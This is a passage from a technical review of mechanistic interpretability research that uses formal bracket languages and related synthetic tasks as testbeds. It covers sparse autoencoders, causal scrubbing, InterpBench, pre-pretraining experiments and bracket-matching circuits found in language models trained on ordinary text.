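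Other results are closer to those from the grammar models. Menon and colleagues report that Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) reached similar conclusions about SAEs and factual knowledge in GPT-2 Small. They also cite Makelov and others (2024), who studied how a model identifies the recipient of an object in a sentence. SAEs trained on text for that task learned meaningful directions, but SAEs trained on general text did no better than ones whose directions were random and frozen. Simple baselines also outperformed SAEs at steering language models on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others.

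Probes have the same weakness, as the belief-state experiments on OLMo-2-1B showed.

The weak prediction has therefore held up, but the stronger claim looks doubtful as a general rule. Researchers also often choose to publish the latents that work well, so a few examples are weak evidence about the average latent. A researcher has to test each latent before relying on its label, in large models as well as small ones.

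Small grammars might also be a poor guide to SAEs. Menon and colleagues point out that interpretable features can be harder to find with the full range of ordinary text than with data for a single task, a complication their formal languages do not show. However, their SAEs reproduced one pattern familiar from other work, in which reconstruction error falls as a power law as the number of latents grows. This suggests that the testbed captures part of how SAEs behave elsewhere, but the pattern concerns reconstruction, while the main problem is whether the latents have any effect.

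### A simplified model that fails on new strings

An SAE replaces a model's activations with a simpler description fitted to a sample of data. Researchers often simplify models in other ways, for example by plotting only the two or three directions in which activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such simplifications still describe the model when the input changes.

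They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), which has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Unlike most of the models that Wen and colleagues trained, these models learned something close to the two-step method of computing depth and then attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

Friedman and colleagues then divided the test strings into three groups. Some had a pattern of opening and closing brackets that appeared in training, but with different bracket types, as with `([])` and `[()]`. Others had new patterns, and the rest nested brackets more deeply than the training strings. The models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper strings, measured on closing brackets at least ten positions from the opening brackets they match.

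The researchers simplified the second head's keys and queries, each a list of 32 numbers. They collected these lists from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation. They then kept only the top few directions, recalculated the attention pattern and ran the rest of the model as usual. If the simplified model still makes the same predictions, it seems safe to study those few directions instead of all 32.

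A made-up example with two directions shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first number in a key is 3 at even depths and −3 at odd ones, while the second distinguishes depths with the same parity:

| Depth | Key | Score for the query (3, 1) | Score after dropping the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 1) | −8 | −9 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | (−3, −1) | −10 | −9 |
| 4 | (3, −1) | 8 | 9 |

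The first number accounts for 90% of the sum of squares, so SVD keeps it. When a string has brackets only at depths 2 and 3, the simplified head still attends more to depth 2. When the brackets are at depths 2 and 4, the original head attends more to depth 2, but the simplified head treats both depths the same.

Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of loss in the trained models. With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. Its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly on some deeper strings, at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Their analysis suggests that the simplified models kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions.

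A different simplification led to the opposite error. The researchers forced the second head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, a change that requires no training data. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new patterns. But it was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, so a researcher using it would have expected the original to generalise better than it did.

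These tests don't require anyone to know the model's algorithm, because researchers can check the simplified model against the original model's behaviour. Using a formal language lets them control which strings are new. A developer who uses a simplified model to predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations is relying on it where these experiments found such models least accurate.

Friedman and colleagues looked for the same effect in somewhat larger models, with four layers of four heads each, that predicted the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on precise use of the context, such as repeating a name from earlier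 in the function. Simplifying one head, which appears to be an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

But deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code often makes the next bracket predictable, so a slightly wrong attention pattern does less harm than in a Dyck language. The lesson about simplification therefore carried over from brackets to code, but the failure with depth did not. Both sets of models were small, so this is only a first step towards large language models.

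Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification on a wider range of data would help in some cases. It would not help if a direction matters for new strings but accounts for too little variation for the simplification to keep it. It also requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs matter.

### Testing a whole explanation at once

The experiments so far concern one latent or one head, but a full explanation of a model makes claims about many parts and how they work together. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a way to give such an explanation a single score. They tried the method on a small transformer that classifies bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced.

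The transformer had three layers with two heads each and read strings of up to 40 round brackets. The team had already studied the model by other means and believed that it applied two tests. A string is balanced if it passes both. A string passes the count test if it has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The depth test works from right to left, and a string passes if every ending of it has at least as many closing as opening brackets.

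According to the explanation, one head in each of the last two layers carries the result of the count test to the output, and the other head in the last layer carries the result of the depth test. If that is right, these heads should be interchangeable between any two strings with the same test results. Causal scrubbing checks this as follows:

1. Choose a reference string, such as `(())`, which passes both tests.
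2. For each count head, choose a random string that gets the same result on the count test, and use the head's output on that string.
3. For the depth head, choose a random string that gets the same result on the depth test, and use its output there.
4. Run every part that the explanation treats as irrelevant on another random string.
5. Combine these outputs and compare the model's verdict with the correct answer for the reference string.
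6. Repeat with many reference strings and calculate the average loss.

For the reference string `(())`, the random choices might be:

| Part of the model | String it receives | Count test | Depth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count head | `())(()` | pass | fail |
| Second count head | `(()))(` | pass | fail |
| Depth head | `()))` | fail | pass |
| Everything else | `)((` | fail | fail |

None of these strings is balanced, and the model never receives the reference string itself. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer "balanced", because each head produces the same result as it would for `(())`.

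The method replaces everything that the explanation permits, all at the same time, which makes it stricter than swapping one head.

The team compared the loss after scrubbing with two extremes. The intact model had a loss of almost zero, while shuffling the model's outputs among the strings gave 4.30. The percentage recovered shows where an explanation falls between them:

```
recovered = 1 − (loss after scrubbing − loss of intact model) / loss after shuffling
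```

More detailed versions of the explanation scored lower:

| Claims tested | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads carry the two test results | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| The same, and how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| The first claim, and how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| All of these together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |

The drop in scores makes sense, because a more specific explanation allows more replacements and small errors add up. But the complete explanation left out a substantial part of what the model does, even though the model is tiny, its task is simple, and the researchers had already studied the model closely.

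The percentages are also hard to interpret. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, better than the complete explanation's 1.22. Even the best score in the table drops from 93% to about 48% if the zero point is 0.57 instead of 4.30.

The explanation has some support, because the scrubbed model was still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The loss is high because the model gives confident answers even when it is wrong. A score of 72% can therefore describe a partly correct explanation, but it does not mean that the model is 72% understood.

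A high score can also hide a mistake. In an earlier version of the explanation, the count heads checked only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal, and this recovered 88%. Adding the condition that the string starts with an opening bracket raised the score to 93%. The missing condition was not apparent from the 88% score because the two versions of the check agree on most strings.

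The score can also rise without the explanation getting better. When the team described the depth head's input in more detail, replacing its parts separately gave a higher score than replacing the whole, apparently because separate replacements diluted misleading signals. The team did not consider this real progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false or incomplete explanation, and propose having an adversary search for the replacements that lower the score most.

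They also applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. The simple two-head account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. The figure rose to 86% when they allowed information to flow through additional pathways. So the familiar description of induction heads was incomplete in this model, as the bracket explanation had been.

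Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led the Redwood team to abandon such work a few months later. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of models that aren't toys. Another comment from the team says of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." It recommends judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms the model might be using.

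That standard is sensible, and some reverse-engineering work has met part of it by predicting a model's errors. Shlegeris's broader conclusion is less well supported. One team's incomplete explanation of a bracket model is evidence that faithful explanations are difficult, but a better method or more work might still improve on it.

### Models with a known circuit

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model whose true algorithm nobody knows. If the score is low, the explanation is missing something, but researchers can't look up what. If the model was compiled from a known program, they can check the explanation against that program. Tracr, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into such models.

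Tracr's compiled weights give each variable its own part of the residual stream, whereas trained networks may store many properties in overlapping directions. A method could therefore succeed on a Tracr model because nothing overlaps, or fail because it relies on patterns that only training produces.

*InterpBench* (2024) is an attempt to combine known circuits with more realistic weights in a collection of 86 transformers. Researchers trained the circuits into the models using strict interchange intervention training, which applies causal interventions during training. Suppose the target program has a variable for depth, and the researchers assign it to one head. They run the model on `(())`, replace that head's output with its output from `(()(`, and penalise the model unless it answers as if the depth were 2. "Strict" refers to the added requirement that replacing components outside the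 circuit must not change the answer.

The benchmark then lets researchers score methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, one such method, tests the connections between components and removes those that make little difference to the output. It was substantially better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which learns which components or connections to keep. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

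Without the known circuits, researchers could have compared the methods only by how well each method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still include the wrong parts, especially if the model can do the task in more than one way.

*InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis and claims that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in its models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is plausible for methods meant to work on any transformer. It is less certain for methods that depend on features of ordinary training, because the strict training procedure also shapes the model in an unusual way.

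Because of that procedure, success on the benchmark is only limited evidence that a method will work on language models. Nothing outside the circuit may affect the answer in an *InterpBench* model, so the model cannot have backup components. In some language models, other parts take over when researchers switch one off. A search that removes connections one at a time could find every connection in an *InterpBench* circuit and still miss an important one in a language model, because a backup hides the effect of removing it.

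The benchmark also specifies circuits at the level of whole components such as attention heads. SAEs are meant to find directions within activations, so testing them properly requires models in which researchers have also fixed those directions. *InterpBench* suggests this as future work. For now, the benchmark is a better test of methods that locate a computation than of methods that describe what a component represents.

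### Whether the best method stays the best

A benchmark is most useful if the method that does best on it also does best on large models. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) directly tested whether this holds in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They studied methods that measure how pairs of input tokens jointly affect a model's output, without looking at the model's internals.

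One of their formal languages contains strings whose first two symbols are the same, such as `aab`. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. A simple measure of interaction replaces each symbol in a pair on its own, then both together:

```
interaction = original − first replaced − second replaced + both replaced

symbols 1 and 2, each replaced with b:   1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2
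symbols 2 and 3, replaced with b and a:  1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0
```

The result correctly shows that the classifier compares the first two symbols and ignores the third. The Shapley interaction index, one of the methods in the study, averages this kind of difference over many combinations of the remaining symbols. A simpler method, group ablation, removes both symbols and measures how much the output changes.

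Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to distinguish valid strings from slightly corrupted ones, and used only networks that classified every training and test string correctly. They argue that such a network must rely on the rules of the grammar. Perfect accuracy gives more confidence about what a network has learned than high accuracy would, although it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The published results are for LSTMs, an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time, but transformers gave similar results.

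For each token, the researchers ranked the other tokens by strength of interaction. In Dyck-2, a bracket's true partner is the one that matches it. A method scores 1 if the true partner always ranks first, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

The choice of replacement mattered as much as the choice of method. Replacing tokens with zeros gave group ablation a score of 0.684 and the Shapley index 0.555. Replacing each bracket with the corresponding bracket of the other type raised both scores to a perfect 1.000. A researcher who had tried only zeros might have rejected two methods that can work perfectly on this task. But choosing the best replacement requires knowing the language, and English has no obvious equivalent of swapping round brackets for square ones.

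The researchers then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they used to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. As the answer key, they took each word's parent in a standard grammatical analysis. In "dogs chase cats", for example, "chase" is the parent of both nouns. Three kinds of replacement were available for both tasks:

| Replacement | Group ablation, Dyck-2 | Group ablation, RoBERTa | Shapley index, Dyck-2 | Shapley index, RoBERTa |
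|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Single tokens drawn by frequency | 0.822 | 0.518 | 0.876 | 0.714 |
| Combinations of tokens drawn from a corpus | 0.938 | 0.491 | 0.923 | 0.696 |

The three replacements ranked in exactly the opposite order on English as on brackets. For both methods, zeros were the worst on brackets and the best on English. Someone who had used Dyck-2 to choose a replacement to use in group ablation would have picked the one that performed no better than chance on RoBERTa.

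This is the most direct evidence here against transferring lessons about methods from formal languages to natural language, but it isn't conclusive. Jumelet and Zuidema note that RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical parents than they assumed. If so, a method that correctly reported how RoBERTa works would get a low score, and the formal-language results may have been a good guide after all. They also warn that it would be premature to conclude that small artificial tasks can never predict results on harder ones. To settle the question, researchers would need a language model in which they had planted a dependency, because ordinary English text doesn't show which dependencies a model uses.

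## Experiments that train on a formal language and then on English

Researchers can put a known structure into a language model by training it on a formal language before training it on English. They call this pre-pretraining because it comes before the usual pretraining on ordinary text. They keep the weights from the first stage but often replace the embeddings, because the two vocabularies have nothing in common. They then train the model on text without freezing any weights.

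If the model learns English faster than one that starts from random weights, it gained something useful from the first stage. To find out what, researchers have to check whether it still uses the parts that handled brackets.

### Nested and crossing brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, used this design to look for hypotheses about how people learn language. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small on four artificial languages, then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. Brackets nested correctly in the first artificial language and could cross in the second. Both languages had the same distribution of distances between matching brackets, so dependency length could not explain a difference in results. The third language repeated each block of ten random tokens, and the fourth was entirely random.

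They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. Crossing brackets gave the lowest perplexity in all three human languages, followed by nested brackets, repetition and random tokens. Adding 1% of crossing brackets to the nested language lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and adding 10% lowered it by 9.

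This is surprising if one thinks of grammar as mostly nested, although references between sentences can cross freely. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky could not tell which aspect of language the crossing brackets had helped with. They measured only perplexity and did not examine the models' internals.

### Four languages and their controls

Hu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what transformers can learn. They expected a formal language to help most if it has hierarchical structure and a C-RASP program, the kind of counting program that transformers tend to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. They chose four languages to separate these properties from the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy:

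| Language | Example | Chomsky hierarchy | C-RASP program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | `((()))` | Context-free | Yes |
| Dyck-k | `([{}])` | Context-free | No |
| Shuffle-Dyck | `([{])}` | Context-sensitive | Yes |
| Copy language | `123123` | Context-sensitive | No |

Dyck-k and Shuffle-Dyck each had 64 bracket types. After pre-pretraining, the researchers trained Pythia-160M models for 10,000 steps, or roughly 665 million tokens, on C4, a collection of web text. Some control models skipped pre-pretraining, while others were pre-pretrained on random strings or on other text from C4.

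Hu and colleagues also tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Another test measured the loss on the second copy of a word list that appears twice in a passage. These are the results with the best length of pre-pretraining for each formal language, and 500 steps for the controls:

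| Pre-pretraining data | Loss on C4 | Text steps saved per step | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| Dyck-k | 3.743 | 3.57 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Other C4 text | 3.754 | 6.65 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Dyck-1 | 3.760 | 3.01 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| None | 3.780 | | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | −0.25 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | −5.97 | 71.2 | 3.409 |
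| Random bits | 3.810 | −6.60 | 71.2 | 3.416 |

Shuffle-Dyck helped most overall. It worked best with 500 steps of brackets. Each of those steps saved 7.15 steps of text, so the model matched the ordinary one about 3,575 text steps earlier. Training on brackets for much longer made the results worse. The copy language did not lower the loss on C4, however long the pre-pretraining lasted, but it did help with repeated lists, which require copying.

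Training on crossing brackets is mainly more efficient than training on nested ones. Dyck-k reached almost the same loss but needed about 1,000 steps. The difference in loss was 0.002, well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.015. The BLiMP scores are also too close to rank the languages.

The results only partly fit the proposed explanation. Dyck-k did better than Dyck-1, even though Dyck-1 has both of the required properties and Dyck-k lacks one. Dyck-1 may have done worse because it has only two symbols. The published generator for Shuffle-Dyck never leaves more than 16 brackets open, and the researchers matched the depths of the bracket languages. The proof that Dyck-k has no C-RASP program relies on unlimited depth, so it may have little bearing on these strings.

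In the C4 control, pre-pretraining on ordinary text lowered the loss by 0.026, two-thirds of the 0.039 reduction from Shuffle-Dyck. Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start of both stages, so some of the gain may come from splitting the training in two. But random strings raised the loss, so the data in the first stage matters too.

To check whether the bracket rule was necessary, the researchers replaced Shuffle-Dyck with imitations that had the same short-range statistics. A trigram imitation, for example, picks each bracket according to how often it follows the previous two. After `([{`, the choice depends only on `[{`, so nothing ensures that the first bracket will close. Models trained on the imitations did worse than models trained on real Shuffle-Dyck. Trigrams came closest, followed by bigrams (pairs) and then single-bracket frequencies. Local statistics therefore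 explain some of the differences between datasets, but not the full benefit of the brackets.

### Testing whether the bracket heads still matter

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model still relied on what it had learned from brackets. They took a model trained only on Shuffle-Dyck and used a pruning algorithm to find the half of its attention heads that best preserved its predictions. After training the model on C4, they kept those heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. For comparison, they also tried keeping random halves and the half that the algorithm had rejected.

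The bracket heads did better than the random sets and the complement on both text prediction and grammar, with a p-value far below 0.001 against the random sets. They did not match the full network, so English also depended on heads that were not needed for brackets. Removing those other heads harmed the model's judgements about morphology (the forms of words) more than those about syntax and meaning, as one would expect if the bracket heads mainly handle structure. But pre-pretraining had also improved morphology, so its benefits were not limited to what the bracket heads seem to handle. On some BLiMP subtasks, the model without pre-pretraining did better.

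This is stronger evidence of reuse than a similar attention pattern would be, because the researchers intervened on the model and measured the effect. However, the test only identifies which heads matter and doesn't show what they compute. Suppose a head finds the opening bracket that matches a closing one after the first stage, then learns to find the previous noun instead during training on English. Keeping this head would help in both stages even though its function had changed.

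A head may also stay important simply because it was influential when training on English began. Hu and colleagues report the pruning test only for Shuffle-Dyck. One could check this explanation by repeating the test with the copy language, which did not lower the loss on C4. If the heads important for copying also outperformed random heads after training on English, continued importance would not be enough to explain why brackets help.

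A more specific test would swap a head's output between sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the key to the cabinet is". If the head links the verb to its subject much as it once linked a closing bracket to an opening one, the swap should change the predicted verb. The head should also pass the corresponding test on brackets before training on English begins. Passing both tests would connect the head's old and new functions, which pruning alone cannot do.

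### How large the saving is

In a larger experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1.63 billion tokens of C4. A model that started with Shuffle-Dyck reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets:

```
saving = 1 − 1.10 / 1.63 ≈ 0.33
```

So the model needed about 33% fewer tokens. This is a large effect for such a short first stage, but both models were still early in training. They had received fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, while a common guideline for making the best use of computing power is about 20.

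In a longer training run, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026, *Logic Before Language*) trained a 254-million-parameter model on a mixture of Dyck and Shuffle-Dyck strings, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was only about 1% lower than that of a model trained on text alone. In the 160-million-parameter experiment, the fall in loss from 3.780 to 3.741 lowered perplexity by about 4%. The two studies used different models and data, but the smaller gain after longer training is a reason not to assume that a 33% saving would persist in a fully trained model.

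*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives a similar warning about grokking, in which a small model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. It notes that current studies have not shown that the quantitative conclusions about grokking transfer directly to large-scale pretraining.

### Replacing brackets with cellular automata

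Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used artificial data that look even less like language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule for changing state based on their neighbours. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and the rule was a small neural network with random weights. The researchers turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token and trained transformers to predict how the grid would develop. Every sequence had a different rule, so the model had to infer it from the earlier grids.

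They trained models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, followed by ordinary text, mathematics or code. These are the final perplexities for the 1.6-billion-parameter models:

| Pre-pretraining data | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Dyck | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |

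Training first on cellular automata reduced perplexity on web text by about 6%, compared with 2% for Dyck. The Dyck language used was the nested one, so the experiment does not compare cellular automata with Shuffle-Dyck. The C4 control brought no benefit on web text or mathematics, which suggests that splitting the training into two stages does not explain the improvement from Dyck in these models. The benefit of cellular automata persisted in the largest runs, where a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of text finished with a perplexity about 6% lower.

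Lee and colleagues tested which weights produce the benefit by resetting some of them to random values before training on text. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance most, for both web text and code. On web text, the model did better when they also reset the MLP and normalisation weights, which suggests that these had become too specialised for cellular automata.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found the opposite for natural language. They pretrained a model on simple algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a sequence or removing its duplicates, and then transferred either the attention weights or the MLP weights. Transferring the MLP weights worked better for English, and transferring the attention weights worked better for code without comments. To reach the same loss on C4, their model needed 55% of the usual text with all the weights transferred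 and 42% with only the MLP weights.

The studies used different artificial data, model sizes and training budgets, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement. The claim that attention carries the transferable structure is therefore too broad. Even where resetting attention removes the benefit, the result only narrows the source to a large group of weights and does not identify a circuit.

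Both studies ruled out one simpler explanation, that pre-pretraining merely gives the weights a more convenient scale. Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to retrieve the value paired with a given key. Training them on Dyck strings beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. In tests across several such tasks, the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the tokens within the artificial sequences, and accuracy dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In the 400-million-parameter models that Lee and colleagues trained, pre-pretraining on cellular automata lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32, but copying only simple statistics of the trained weights lowered it to just 17.77.

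### More heads that look for repetition

Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads. They gave the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, such as `7 4 9 7 4 9`. At the second `7`, an induction head should attend to the first `4`, which followed the first `7`. They measured this attention and subtracted the attention to the same position when the second half was a different random sequence.

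They counted a head if it scored above the 99th percentile for models with random weights. By definition, about 1% of the heads in the random models pass this threshold. Models trained on cellular automata had 22 times as many, so roughly a fifth of their heads passed.

The comparison with random weights shows that training on cellular automata can produce this attention pattern without any language. It doesn't show that this training produces more induction heads than training on text does, because the researchers did not count the heads in text-trained models. The test measures only where a head attends. Nobody intervened on these heads to test whether they affect the model's predictions or explain the lower perplexity on English.

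### Logical derivations

Cheng and colleagues argue that brackets and sorting tasks capture too little of the structure of language. They instead used formal proofs built from 247 patterns of inference. For example, given the premises `F`, `F → P` and `P → Q` and the goal `Q`, a proof first derives `P` and then `Q`. The model had to predict the next step from the premises, the goal and the steps so far.

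They compared this data with a bracket mixture and a mixture of algorithmic tasks, using about 2.5 billion tokens of each before the 100 billion tokens of text. They then tested the models on 17 basic skills in areas such as morphology and reading comprehension. They also removed 40% of the weights to find out how well the models kept these skills:

| Pre-pretraining data | Perplexity | Accuracy on skills (%) | Relative loss of accuracy after pruning (%) |
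|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3 | 24.7 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 11.088 | 76.8 | 31.6 |
| Dyck and Shuffle-Dyck | 11.074 | 80.3 | 22.0 |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4 | 14.4 |

The model trained on logic reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model. The logic and bracket models had the same perplexity, so the average quality of their predictions did not show their difference in skills. All four models scored similarly on BLiMP, with the bracket model slightly ahead.

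There are two reasons for caution about the seven-point lead over brackets. Cheng and colleagues trained only one model per condition for the full 100 billion tokens, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs. They also kept only skills on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which could favour pre-pretraining over ordinary training.

The logic model's activations varied along fewer directions than those of the other models, and this difference persisted throughout training on text. Cheng and colleagues link it to the model's resistance to pruning. They did not identify the heads that carried out logical steps or test whether the model used those heads for English, so their study is evidence of a lasting effect on the model's organisation but not of the reuse of a particular circuit.

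### From reuse to models trained only on text

The pruning test supports the claim that attention heads trained on brackets can also help a model process English. This makes it more plausible that the two tasks share some computation, but it does not show that a model trained only on English would develop the same circuit. Hu and colleagues found bracket heads in their English model because they had first trained it on brackets. A model trained on English from random weights could learn to handle the same sentences in another way.

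What a model trains on first seems to have a lasting effect. Among the models that Lee and colleagues trained on text, those without pre-pretraining attended to distant tokens in early layers and closer ones in late layers, while those that had started with cellular automata did the reverse. Cheng and colleagues found that the activations of their logic model differed from those of the text-only model mainly in the middle layers, even after both had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. These measurements are too coarse to prove that the circuits differ, but they make it unsafe to assume they are the same. Pre-pretraining experiments also cannot show whether text-only models contain bracket circuits at all.

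The design could still help test interpretability methods. Researchers could start from a model with a known circuit, train it on English, and check at intervals whether a method can still find the circuit among everything else the model has learned. They would need to confirm with interventions that the circuit had survived, since training on text could change it. The resulting model would be closer to a real language model than a network that only matches brackets.

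None of these studies measures a safety property. They test text prediction, grammar, retrieval, mathematics, programming and resistance to pruning, but not deception, hidden triggers or whether an auditor can predict harmful behaviour.

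## Observations of the same algorithms in models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary training data is full of brackets, from parentheses and quotations on web pages to nested lists and function calls in code. A model trained only on such text might develop the circuits found in testbeds. Researchers have looked for these circuits in models ranging from about 3 million parameters to one of Anthropic's commercial Claude models. They have found attention heads that match brackets and heads that count, but some resemble the testbed algorithms more closely than others.

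### A bracket circuit in a small language model

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues reported one of these circuits in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their transformer had two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large, varied collection of text that includes code.

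They followed each head through training with a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. Imagine changing a head's weights slightly. If the head does something simple, many nearby settings work almost as well, but if it has memorised hundreds of phrases, few do. Write vol(t) for the volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by less than t:

```
coefficient = −log₂( vol(t/2) / vol(t) )     as t approaches 0
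```

For example, if the loss rises as w² in a single weight w, the volume is proportional to √t, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the coefficient is 1/4. Nobody can compute these volumes for a real head, so Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones and averaging the increase in loss. They trust the resulting order of the heads more than the estimated values.

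In the second layer, heads that carried out simple algorithms, such as induction and bracket matching, tended to have low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many phrases had high ones. The coefficient doesn't show what a head does, so the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples. For one second-layer head, 98% of these predictions closed a pair opened earlier, with valid nesting in between. The pairs included quotation marks and Markdown symbols as well as brackets. The head attended mainly to the opening symbol.

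The coefficient was more useful for finding the rest of the circuit. Wang and colleagues also measured it on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple patterns. Partway through training, this version began to fall for several first-layer heads while it rose in the second layer. They suspected that the first-layer heads were switching from memorised phrases to supplying information to the second layer. Early in training, one of these heads helped to complete words such as "transformation", but by the end, removing it mainly impaired the model's ability to close brackets.

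They tested this on artificial sentences with parentheses. Averaging out the second-layer bracket head sharply increased the loss. They then averaged out the first-layer heads but let the change reach only the bracket head, a technique called path patching. This increased the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at about the point in training when the coefficients had changed. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. So the second-layer head apparently needs little from the first layer to match a single pair, but relies on it when one pair is inside another.

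The two-step method for Dyck languages divides the work in a similar way. That method requires the first layer to compute depth, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether their first-layer heads do this, so they have located the circuit without identifying its algorithm. They say that, as far as they know, nobody had previously found a circuit that recognises a nested Dyck language in a transformer trained on natural language. "Recognises" is a strong word, because the experiments show that the circuit helps to close nested brackets, not that it handles every valid string. They also trained three more models from different random initialisations, but they compared the types of head and their complexity curves, not the bracket circuit.

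### Why code models miscount parentheses

Larger models still make mistakes with brackets. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on lines of code such as `print(str(str(247`, where the correct next token is `)))`. The models' vocabularies have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so a model has to choose the right number in one step. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when it was four.

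Multiplying a head's output by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the head favours. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 heads favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time for at least one number of parentheses. Only one head did so for all four numbers, and it was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%.

A model can therefore contain a reliable component and still give the wrong answer, because the final scores add up the contributions of all components. Here is a made-up example in which the right answer is `)))`:

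| Component | Score for `))` | Score for `)))` |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 1 | 3 |
| Unreliable head A | 2 | 1 |
| Unreliable head B | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |
| Total with the reliable head doubled | 7 | 8 |

MLP neurons add to the noise. One neuron in CodeLlama promoted `)` when its activation was negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it was positive, so it could not promote `)))` without also promoting `))))`.

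Rai and colleagues used a method similar to the one in the last row of the table to correct the errors. They ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads did the same for every model and task except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, an exception the researchers could not explain.

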